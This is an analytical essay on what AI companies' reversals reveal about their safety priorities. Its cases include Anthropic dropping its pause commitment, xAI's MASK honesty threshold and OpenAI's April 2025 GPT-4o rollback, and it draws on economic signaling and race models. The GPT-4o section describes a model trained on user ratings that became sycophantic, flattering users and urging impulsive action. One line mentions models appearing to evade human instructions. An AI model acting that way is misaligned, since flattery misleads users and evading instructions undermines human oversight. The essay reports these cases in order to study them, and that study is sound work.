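# What reversed decisions show about AI companies' priorities under pressure

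## What counts as a reversal, and what outsiders hope to learn from it

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) often reverse their own decisions. They withdraw features, bring back retired models, rewrite safety policies and delay releases. In February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, moved towards less caution when it dropped a promise to stop developing or releasing a model if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, as Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It reversed itself again in November, this time towards more caution, when it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how closely a model's behavior matches what people intend), as Ortutay reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

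Outsiders cannot observe how a company's leaders weigh safety against revenue in private, but they can see what the company does when the two conflict. A decision that contradicts an earlier one is often the clearest public sign of such a conflict. Regulators and safety researchers look for these signs, and investors now have reason to as well. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, Sharma argued in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (2026) that investors should test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target.

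A reversal is any public decision by a company that undoes or contradicts one of its earlier decisions or promises, in either direction. A rollback returns a released product to an earlier version or removes a feature from it, while a walk-back withdraws or softens a statement, policy or promise. Anthropic's February decision was a walk-back. The November delay was neither, because it changed a training schedule. It also seemed inconsistent with what Anthropic had been telling investors. A month before the delay, the AI commentator Mowshowitz had read the company's prospectus, the document a company publishes before it first sells shares, and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did.

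A company can also contradict a promise without rewording it. In August 2025 xAI, the developer of the Grok models, published a rule against deploying any model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time on the test, according to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI said the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding.

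Reversals are only part of the record, though, because companies sometimes keep to their decisions under pressure. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, as Nolan recounts in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). A collection of reversals alone would omit this episode, which is at least as relevant to priorities as most reversals are.

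### Sorting reversals

Four questions sort the cases: what the company reversed, in which direction, who pushed, and what the change cost.

A company may reverse a product change, a written policy, or a decision about training or release. It can often undo a product change within days. A policy mostly governs future conduct, so a change to it may have no visible effect for a year or more. If a company delays training or a release, it can't recover the lost time by reversing that decision.

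A reversal's direction can be hard to classify because a single decision can be more cautious in some ways and less in others. In February Anthropic gave up its pause commitment, a promise to stop training or release if the required safeguards were missing. It also moved its strongest future security standard into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Yet it kept every safeguard already in force and added regular public reports on the risks of its models. Williams and Freund, who write for the research organization GovAI, disliked the update at first but viewed it more favorably after working through it. Observers who count the change simply as "less caution" are making a judgment about how much the lost promise matters compared with the new reports.

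Pressure to reverse a decision may come from users, paying customers, rivals, governments, courts or staff. Often outsiders have only the company's own account of it. Anthropic blamed rivals for its February change, arguing that if it slowed down alone, less careful developers would take the lead. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no particular incident had caused the delay. Ortutay notes that pressure on the whole industry had grown in the preceding months, after AI models appeared to evade human instructions. The source of the pressure matters because giving way to a few large customers may reveal a good deal about a company's preferences, unlike obeying a court order, which reveals little.

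Of the four, how much the company gave up is the hardest to determine. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", as quoted in Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026). Lifland, writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), welcomed the announcement as a step in the right direction, but his group holds that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. The two assessments use different standards. Lifland asks how much safer the world becomes, but judging a company's priorities requires knowing how much it gave up, which can be a lot even when the delay does little for the world.

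### The promises that exist to be broken

A commitment is a company's published statement that it will or will not do something. The leading AI companies made their first large joint set on 21 July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed with the US government on eight voluntary commitments. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) includes promises to test models before release, partly through independent experts, and to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. The companies also promised to report publicly what their systems can and cannot do, and to develop ways for users to recognize AI-generated content. None of the eight commitments requires a company to withhold a model that fails its tests.

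Sixteen organizations went further on 21 May 2024 by signing the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable and, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below them. Each also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The commitments allow that the signers' approaches "may evolve", in which case the signers would explain the changes and the reasons in public updates. A signer can therefore weaken its framework and still keep the promise about updates, provided that it publicly explains what it changed and why. A silent revision, meaning a material change that the company's own account of the revision does not identify, falls short of that promise even if the new wording is sensible.

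A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it tests models for severe risks and what it must do when a model proves dangerous. These risks are mainly help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research itself. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that had a framework by December 2025. Six of the original Seoul signers are missing from METR's list: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. An organization that never delivers what it promised has failed to keep a commitment, but it has not made a public decision that anyone could date or examine as a reversal.

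Most frameworks rest on if-then commitments, an idea that Holden Karnofsky helped to develop in 2023 and explained in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A company promises to have safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delay deployment or development if it needs time to prepare them. In Karnofsky's example, the tripwire is a model's ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The company may then offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice, and it must store the weights where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get them. If it cannot do both, it should neither deploy nor even store the model until it can.

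Deciding whether a model has reached the tripwire takes judgment. The ideal experiment would give novices a model and basic equipment and see whether they could make a weapon, but nobody can responsibly run it. Evaluators instead use easier tests, such as sets of biology questions, and reason that a model that does badly on these would also fail at the harder task. A high score is weaker evidence that a model has the dangerous capability, since a model that answers the questions well may still give poor advice in a laboratory. Karnofsky recommends a buffer, so that the safeguards are required when tests suggest the capability is near.

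He also saw a political attraction in the design. People who expect dangerous capabilities soon and people who never expect them can sign the same promise, because it demands little beyond testing until a model approaches the tripwire. But the design also gives a company a reason to conclude that its models are still some way from the tripwire. Karnofsky later led the work on the RSP version that dropped the pause commitment, and Gallagher quotes him as saying that the old version had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result. But a company that did yield to this pressure would not need to reverse its promise, because it would never declare that the condition had been met.

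Frameworks differ in what they commit a company to and how precisely. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight, a count that predates Anthropic's February 2026 change. All twelve include provisions for revising them. In 2024 OpenAI ruled out deploying any model that still scored above "medium" risk after safeguards, while Google DeepMind listed possible safeguards and left the choice among them to be made case by case. Outsiders can check a particular release against OpenAI's rule far more easily. Some frameworks also had an escape clause, which lets the company drop a commitment under stated conditions, usually the conduct of rivals. Anthropic's old RSP had one in a footnote.

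Governments have since given the frameworks some legal force. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier AI companies to publish a framework and follow it, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI places similar duties on companies that sign it. Companies still decide what goes into their frameworks, and Gallagher points out that a violation of SB 53 costs at most $1 million.

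### What a few weeks are worth

That penalty is tiny beside the sums at stake in the market. Anthropic and OpenAI lead that market and are closely matched. On 26 November 2026, Parekh's *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (2026) gave their models the same score and valued each company at roughly $1.2 trillion. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $81 billion a year at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Mills's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) put OpenAI's at $50 billion earlier that month, or about $70 billion by Anthropic's accounting method, which counts the full price of sales through cloud partners. The two companies' combined annual rate rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to You and Bye's *An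 update on AI’s most important number* (2026).

Anthropic's revenue rate had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July, so it rose by more than $1 billion a week over the next three months. The company would not lose six weeks of that growth in a six-week delay, because customers keep buying the existing models. But buyers compare models, and a company that falls behind grows more slowly within a quarter. Mowshowitz linked Anthropic's relatively weak third quarter, when revenue grew by "only" 45 percent, to a period when its models compared poorly with its rivals'. The company has also committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects about half of that to fall due by the end of 2030. Since 19 November it has had public shareholders. It warned them in its prospectus that safety measures may slow its progress against competitors and affect revenue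 growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

### Values, beliefs and abilities

Outsiders hope to learn whether a company will keep its safety commitments when doing so hurts its business. While every model is well below the threshold that triggers a commitment, a careful company and a careless one can both publish it and both will keep it. Their conduct differs only once keeping it means giving up a launch, a large customer or a lead over a rival.

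People disagree about whether companies will keep such policies under pressure. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, whom Gallagher cites, predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard the policies as soon as they became inconvenient. They argued that frontier models cost billions to train and that the investors and computing suppliers who pay for them will not tolerate promises that reduce returns, so even a company founded for safety has to behave like one that maximizes profit. Amodei claims in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, which would refute their prediction if true. He has an interest in the claim, so it needs checking case by case. So does the prediction, since a company that drops one promise may be keeping others to its own disadvantage.

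Even when a company has clearly dropped a promise, the reason remains uncertain. The company may value safety less than it did, or less than it let people think. Critics usually have this explanation in mind, and it is the only one of the three discussed here that is strictly about priorities.

A company may also reverse a decision because its beliefs have changed while its values have stayed the same. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that he was calling for a slower pace because he had become convinced over a few months that investment in risk prevention was no longer enough, partly because AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer. A change in belief can also make a company less cautious. Someone who thinks that a lone pause hands the lead to reckless developers will oppose one, however much they fear a catastrophe. But this belief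 is also the most convenient one for a company to hold, and the reversal alone doesn't show whether the company holds it for that reason or because of evidence.

Finally, the company may be unable to do what it promised. Some safeguards may not exist yet. Karnofsky maintains that the highest security standard under discussion, which the research organization RAND calls Security Level 5, is not currently possible. The company may be unable to adopt other safeguards because it has already committed money elsewhere or owes duties to other people. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that Delaware law requires the company to balance its stockholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of those its conduct affects. That duty allows the company to give up profit for safety, but not to ignore its stockholders.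 Inability is a weaker excuse when the company knew about the obstacle when it made the promise, or created the obstacle afterwards by signing contracts that only rapid growth can pay for.

Outsiders can test these explanations because they lead to different forecasts. A company that changed a decision because of new evidence should change it back if the evidence shifts again, even when that costs money. A company held back by its rivals should tighten its safeguards once they tighten theirs. Anthropic has made the second forecast unusually easy to check. As Williams and Freund read its new policy, the company will adopt stronger safeguards if other developers do so or if it gains a clear lead. If either happens and Anthropic doesn't strengthen its safeguards, its February 2026 appeal to competition will be much harder to believe.

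## Theory: when a reversal is evidence about priorities

Economists have long inferred what people value from what they choose. Paul Samuelson began this work, known as revealed preference, in 1938, hoping to rid economics of utility, which most economists thought impossible to measure. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) describes how the theory became a practical tool. By 1967, economists could use a finite set of observed choices to construct a utility function, a numerical ranking of options, and use it to predict choices people had not yet made. Judging whether an AI company will keep its safety policy in a crisis requires the same kind of prediction.

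The method requires choices to be consistent. Its basic rule, the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that someone who picks X when Y is available should never pick Y and reject X from another set that contains both. A reversal looks like a violation of this rule, so something must have changed, but the choices alone don't show what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a visitor who stays at a friend's house for tea when the alternative is to go home, but leaves in a hurry on his next visit, when the friend offers him tea or cocaine. He may like tea as much as before but think differently of his friend. Likewise, an AI company's managers can change their plans because they learn from a rival's release that a capability is easier to build than they had thought.

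Choices depend on beliefs even when the options stay the same. Beck describes Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado cream. An observer who concludes that Sam likes wasabi will mispredict what she eats next. Similarly, a company that releases a model it wrongly believes to be harmless has not shown that it would knowingly release a dangerous one.

Amartya Sen criticized revealed preference theory early on, in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), and later stressed that people act on commitments, such as moral maxims and traditions, as well as on concern for their own welfare. According to *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, he also argued that behavior may serve covert, strategic ends, and that only evidence can settle whether it does. This worry applies strongly to AI companies, because their managers know that outsiders judge the companies'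 character by their decisions.

Constraints can also force a reversal. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI lab that promises to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and to limit how long it will delay development. The lab can stay under the cap only if it has accumulated enough safety knowledge by the deadline. If safety research is not productive enough, the lab cannot keep both promises however it divides its computing power, and it will break one of them whatever it values.

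Companies are a harder case because preferences are states of mind, and institutions don't have minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia says we can still speak of an institution's preferences as "reconstructed from choice". In this sense, a company's priorities are the weights on safety and revenue that best predict its decisions. Those weights can change when one executive gains influence over another, even if nobody at the company has changed their mind.

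### How far a reversal should move opinion

Several explanations will fit almost any reversal, so an observer has to ask how much better one fits than another. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of the observation under one explanation by its probability under the other. The observer should update by multiplying their prior odds by this ratio, and a ratio near 1 leaves the odds almost unchanged.

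Suppose, for illustration, that a company is either safety-led or revenue-led, and an observer considers the two equally likely. The company releases a faulty update to its chatbot and users complain. A safety-led company would withdraw the update quickly 90 percent of the time, and a revenue-led one would do so 80 percent of the time, to avoid losing users. Later the company must decide whether to hold back an important model, which would be very expensive. A safety-led company would hold it back 30 percent of the time, and a revenue-led one 5 percent. The table treats each decision separately, starting from even odds.

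| What the company does | If safety-led | If revenue-led | Likelihood ratio | Belief that it is safety-led |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraws the update quickly | 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 53% |
| Leaves the update in place | 10% | 20% | 0.5 | 33% |
| Delays the model at great expense | 30% | 5% | 6 | 86% |
| Releases the model on schedule | 70% | 95% | 0.74 | 42% |

The quick rollback hardly changes the observer's view of the company's priorities, while a refusal to roll back would have changed it a good deal. About fifteen quick rollbacks would provide as much evidence as one expensive delay, but only if they were independent, which is unlikely when the same managers respond to the same kind of complaint.

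The result for the delay depends heavily on the assumption that a revenue-led company would delay a model only 5 percent of the time. Such companies also delay models because the product is unfinished or because they fear lawsuits. If they would do so 15 percent of the time, the ratio falls to 2 and the observer's belief that the company is safety-led reaches only 67 percent. The result also depends on the observer's starting belief. Using the original figures, a skeptic who gave the company a 10 percent chance of being safety-led would end at 40 percent after the delay. Two people can therefore agree on how strongly a decision favors one explanation and still disagree about whether the company is safety-led.

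### What talk can convey

Companies explain their reversals and often announce their intentions in advance. Economists call such statements cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making them, whether or not they are true. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender whose message guides a receiver's decision. In the model, the sender in effect reports only the range in which the truth lies, and messages can convey more when the two sides want similar things.

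In a simple example, a model's danger is anywhere from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. A regulator wants restrictions that match the danger exactly, the company wants them 0.1 looser, and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its ideal. The regulator can then believe at most two messages from the company, "low risk" for danger below 0.7 and "high risk" for danger above it. The regulator sets restrictions at the middle of the reported range, 0.35 or 0.85. A company whose model is exactly at 0.7 would like restrictions of 0.6, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to prefer either message. "Low risk" thus covers 70 percent of all possible models, even though the company has not lied. If the company wanted restrictions 0.25 looser, the regulator could learn nothing from its messages.

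Even when the sender and receiver of a message have similar interests, they may settle into a pattern in which messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) notes that every game of this type has such an outcome, and that it is the only outcome when the sender wants the same response whatever the truth is. Public support for slowing down comes close to that case. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI voiced support soon after Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026. These statements reveal little about priorities, because the head of a company with no intention of slowing down would also want the public to see it as responsible.

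*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from talk that nobody can verify to disclosures that cannot be false. A safety framework falls somewhere between the two. Outsiders can check parts of it, but California's fines for violations are too small to move it far from unverifiable talk.

### Actions that others would not copy

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains how an action can be believable when words are not. In its model, employers can't see how productive an applicant is, but education is harder for less productive people. Employers can therefore learn something about an applicant's productivity from a degree, even if it taught the applicant nothing useful. An action that was equally hard and equally rewarding for everyone would not separate more productive applicants from less productive ones, however hard it was.

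A delayed release can be a costly signal even if careful and careless companies lose about the same revenue from it, because a careful company places a higher value on reducing risk. Suppose that a delay costs $2 billion in lost business and earns $1 billion in goodwill from customers, regulators and recruits. A company that values the reduction in risk at $1.5 billion comes out $0.5 billion ahead by delaying. One that values it at $0.2 billion would lose $0.8 billion, so it releases on time. But if the goodwill were worth $2.5 billion, both companies would delay, and an observer couldn't tell from the delay which one was careful.

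The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes how Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 because of the model's cybersecurity abilities. The AI critic Gary Marcus treats the episode as hype in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, noting that Anthropic's valuation rose sharply afterwards and that the company released Mythos with guardrails two months later. Withholding the model may not have caused the rise, but if investors do reward restraint, then restraint is weaker evidence of a company's priorities.

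CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, counts a statement as a costly signal if the sender will suffer political, reputational or monetary losses for backing down. It calls public commitments to test models "tying hands", because a company loses little unless it breaks them. Money spent on test facilities is a sunk cost, which a company can't recover by changing its mind. A company pays for continuing verification in installments, so it can end that signal by stopping the payments. Investment in more interpretable models is expensive at first, but a company may earn some of it back over time.

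The idea of tying hands owes much to the political scientist James Fearon, who argued in the 1990s that leaders who threaten another country in public and then back down lose standing at home. That risk makes a public threat more believable than a private one. A company that publishes a safety framework similarly risks losing standing with its staff, customers and regulators if it backs down. Survey experiments can measure how much an audience punishes a retreat, but an audience can't punish one it never notices. A company that wants to weaken a promise therefore has a reason to revise it without announcing the change.

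### Why a sincere promise can fail

A company may make a promise sincerely and later have good reason to break it, even though its values haven't changed. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analyzed this problem, called time inconsistency, in 1977. *Kydland and Prescott* (2004), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, illustrates it with prescription drugs. A government offers patents and high prices so that companies will develop new drugs. Once a drug exists, the best policy is to revoke the patent and let everyone buy it cheaply. Because drugmakers can foresee this, they invest less.

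A promise to pause has the same structure. It can help the company immediately by reassuring regulators, attracting cautious staff and perhaps encouraging rivals to make similar promises. The drawback comes only when a model reaches the threshold and the company has to pause. By then the company already has most of the benefits, and it may do better by releasing the model than by pausing. Anthropic's dropped pause commitment fits this pattern, but it also fits other explanations.

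Time inconsistency gives careful and careless companies alike a reason to break promises, so a broken promise is weaker evidence of bad faith than it seems. Skeptical listeners also have reason to discount the promise from the start. In the Nobel committee's summary, quoted by Econlib, policymakers who cannot commit in advance to a rule will often not carry out the most desirable policy later. The remedy is to attach a large enough penalty to breaking the promise. The penalty needed depends on how much the company values safety, and this dependence also limits what outsiders can learn from a broken promise.

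### A bound on what a broken promise shows

Let C be the commercial cost of a pause, B the penalty for breaking the promise, and s the safety benefit of the pause as the company weighs it, all in dollars. The company keeps its promise if

s + B ≥ C.

If the company breaks its promise to pause, outsiders learn only that it valued the pause's safety benefit (s) at less than the commercial cost of pausing (C) minus the penalty for breaking the promise (B). For example, if the commercial cost were $6 billion and the penalty $1 billion, they would learn that the company valued the safety benefit at less than $5 billion.

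That alone doesn't show how much the company values safety, because the benefit s is the value v that the company places on avoiding a catastrophe multiplied by the reduction r in the probability of one that it expects from its own pause. Suppose a company puts v at $1 trillion and expects its pause to lower the probability by one percentage point. Then s is $10 billion and it keeps the promise. Later its managers conclude that rivals will keep racing regardless, so the pause would lower the probability by only a tenth of a point. Now s is $1 billion, s + B is $2 billion, and the company breaks its promise although it values safety exactly as much as before. Another company, which puts v at $100 billion and still expects a reduction of a full point, also has an s of $1 billion and breaks its promise. Outsiders see the same decision from both companies, even though one values avoiding a catastrophe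 ten times as much as the other.

The broken promise does imply that v is less than (C − B)/r. In the example, v is at most $500 billion if the company expected to reduce the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, and at most $5 trillion if it expected a tenth of a point. This upper limit grows without bound as r approaches zero. If managers think that pausing alone helps reckless rivals, r is negative, and caring more about catastrophe makes them more eager to continue.

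As the penalty for breaking a promise grows, a broken promise becomes stronger evidence about a company's priorities, and a kept promise becomes weaker evidence. With B at $5.5 billion, a company that breaks its promise must have valued the benefit of the pause at less than $0.5 billion. But once B exceeds C, even a company that gives safety no weight will keep its promise. Strict enforcement may therefore be excellent for safety and still make it harder to tell which companies would have been careful without it.

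The bound can also be used to estimate the likelihood ratio. Suppose v is $1 trillion for a safety-led company and $100 billion for a revenue-led one, and C − B is still $5 billion. The safety-led company breaks its promise if it expects the pause to lower the probability of catastrophe by less than half a percentage point, and the revenue-led company does so if it expects less than five points. An observer can't see what the managers expect, but guesses that at either company there is a 60 percent chance they expect less than half a point and a 95 percent chance they expect less than five. A broken promise is then only about 1.6 times as likely from the revenue-led company, so an observer who starts at even odds becomes 61 percent confident that the company is revenue-led. A kept promise is eight times as likely from the safety-led company (40 percent against 5), and would make the same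 observer 89 percent confident that the company is safety-led.

This asymmetry comes from the guess that managers expect little from a lone pause. If internal documents showed that they had expected a reduction of two points, the broken promise would show that the company was not safety-led, because a safety-led company in this example would have kept it. Evidence about what managers believed at the time can therefore be more useful than further examples of broken promises.

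### What models of AI races find

The benefit of a pause depends on what rivals do, a problem that researchers increasingly study with formal models. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) credits Armstrong and colleagues with showing in 2016 how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. Researchers have since modeled when restraint can survive despite this effect.

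In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms care only about profit. Each chooses how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed pace somewhere in between. Once the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms face the risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's own capability raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's capability lowers it at a smaller rate β. Safety advances at g, a fraction of full speed. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single number that summarizes how much the risk of disaster reduces the value of racing:

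- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and they cannot sustain a lasting agreement to keep pace with safety.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable. Each firm's best course depends on how it expects the other to respond.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and all-out racing is not, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does.

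In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. If a firm with a small lead slows down and its rival follows a pacing strategy, both settle into a permanently safe pace. If the rival will race whatever happens, slowing down until the rival catches up is worth 0.3396 to the leader for each unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 for racing at once. A profit-maximizing firm would therefore race, although the difference is only about 1.5 percent.

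So a company could promise to pause, lose confidence in its rival and break the promise without any change in its priorities. The firms in the model put no value on the lives that a disaster might cost, but they still slow down when the threat to their own profits is large enough. Restraint when profits are threatened this much also shows only that a company fears a disaster, not that it cares about anyone else.

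Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model internally and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the model. A longer delay lets a firm that abandons restraint build a bigger lead before its rival can respond. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint may survive only if the delay is short enough.

The firms in this model make no formal promises. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies what promises add when someone can punish those who break them. Developers in the paper's model can work safely, which is slower and costs money, or unsafely, which is 1.5 times as fast in the main example. A developer that wins by working unsafely may suffer a disaster and lose everything. Developers tend to copy strategies that have done well.

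Without promises or punishment, whether developers work safely depends on the chance of disaster. At the speeds in the example, unsafe work is better for everyone if that chance is below about 33 percent, because the gains from speed outweigh the losses. Above about 78 percent, developers choose safety on their own. Between those figures, they would be better off if all of them worked safely, but competition favors those who work unsafely.

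Han and colleagues then let pairs of developers promise each other to work safely. The promise binds only if both make it, and a developer that refuses faces no penalty. If one of them cheats, the other can slow it down by giving up some of its own speed. When a punisher can give up 30 percent of its speed to take away two-thirds of the cheater's, the promises work well. In the lower part of the middle range, the most successful developers promise safety, keep the promise if the other side has made it too, and punish cheats. When a punisher must give up all of its speed, some developers make the promise and cheat. Punishment by an outside institution gives similar results, and smaller penalties work less well in the middle range.

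The voluntary commitments of 2023 and 2024 set no penalties, which puts them closer to the version with cheats. In the model, the most successful safe developers work unsafely when the other side won't commit, which is a reason not to read an escape clause as a sign of indifference. But the model assumes that a developer can see when its partner cheats. Outsiders often can't tell whether an AI company has kept a promise, which makes punishment much harder to apply.

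### Signals that nobody planned

Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, doubts that formal promises are the best evidence of a company's priorities. She argues that a statement of ethical intent works as a signal only if the companies that make it reliably behave differently from those that don't. The people who write a set of principles may be honest about their intentions, but the document may still be useless for predicting what the company will do, because other people and other incentives determine that.

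Rosenstock compares signals by how hard they are to fake. A gazelle that jumps high when it sees a predator shows that it is agile, since a weak animal can't make the jump. A poisonous frog warns predators with bright colors, but harmless frogs can have the same colors. Most corporate principles are more like the frog's colors than the gazelle's jump. Companies also give off what Rosenstock calls "natural" signals, which come from ordinary business and aren't meant to communicate anything. She argues that when outsiders ask for promises, they invite every company to seek the rewards of promising without following through. They might learn more from general signs of trustworthiness, such as how the company behaved in similar situations before.

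A hurried reversal can be evidence of a company's priorities because the company has little time to design its response for an audience. When it has only a few hours to respond to a faulty product, the order in which it deals with user safety, publicity and revenue may reflect how much it values each. A planned change to a safety policy, by contrast, usually comes with an explanation written with critics in mind.

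Rosenstock acknowledges that unplanned signals also have a weakness: once people reward them, companies have a reason to produce them for their own sake, and they lose their meaning. If investors began to judge companies by how quickly they withdrew faulty products, quick withdrawals would become routine and even less informative than they are now. There are also fewer unplanned signals to choose from than promises that someone could design. Rosenstock's argument is conceptual, and she does not measure how well either kind of signal predicts conduct, so it remains unclear which is the better predictor.

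### Predictions

If the illustrative figures for rollbacks are roughly right, companies with very different reputations will withdraw faulty products at similar speeds once users complain. The exceptions should be better evidence of priorities, especially when a company leaves a known fault in place or removes a feature that users like and pay for. Costly delays should be rarer than rollbacks and vary more between companies. If these delays reflect priorities, some should occur even when the company can expect little publicity or goodwill from them.

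Time inconsistency implies that companies will weaken their promises shortly before a model would trigger them. If a company changes a promise years before its models come near the threshold, or soon after new evidence about the risk appears, the change is better explained by a change of belief. Promises that carry legal penalties for backing down, or that outsiders can easily check, should last longer than vague voluntary ones. Companies can also be expected to make their least defensible changes where readers are least likely to notice them. Public support for a slower pace should be a poor guide to which companies slow down.

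The hardest claim to check is that a company broke a promise because pausing while rivals continued would have achieved nothing. If that was the real reason, records from the time should show managers discussing how rivals would respond and how much risk a pause would remove. Records showing that managers discussed only launch dates and revenue would count against the claim.

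## Products withdrawn, restored or changed after release

Several product changes in 2025 and 2026 test the prediction that very different companies will withdraw faulty products at similar speeds once users complain. They also show how often safety conflicts with revenue after a release. Decisions made during such conflicts reveal the most about a company's priorities.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

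OpenAI released GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and occasionally updated its personality and helpfulness. An update that finished rolling out on 25 April 2025 made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which OpenAI published earlier the same week, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

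The problem came from the model's training. OpenAI first trains a model to imitate ideal responses written by people or other models. It then has the model answer prompts, scores each answer with a set of reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. These signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the weight given to each affects how the finished model behaves. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses.

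Adding an extra signal to training can change which answers score highest. Suppose, hypothetically, that the main signal scores an honest answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score them at 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 20 percent of the total, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.66. At 40 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68, and training pushes the model towards flattery even though the main signal still scores the honest answer higher.

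OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes in the update had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The update also changed the model's memory of earlier conversations and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and OpenAI could say only that each may have contributed to the sycophancy.

Before a launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of a model's abilities and behavior, safety tests, and hands-on trials by its own experts. It also ran A/B tests, which compare the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of other users. The April update generally did well in the automated tests, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the experts said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly name sycophancy, and some worried more about tone and style. OpenAI had no launch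 test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while.

The company then chose the numbers over the experts' impressions and launched, which it later described as "the wrong call". The software developer Willison (2025) considered this decision the biggest mistake of the episode in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's post of the same name.

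The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. To reduce the damage quickly, the company changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation) late that night. On Monday 28 April it began returning ChatGPT to the previous version of GPT-4o, a process that took about 24 hours.

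This rollback is consistent with almost any set of priorities. The people in the A/B test had liked the update, so a company that cared only about quick approval had some reason to keep it. But OpenAI also faced public complaints, and people who can't trust a chatbot's praise may stop using it. Neither of OpenAI's statements includes figures for how usage or subscriptions changed over those few days, so outsiders can't tell whether the rollback hurt its business.

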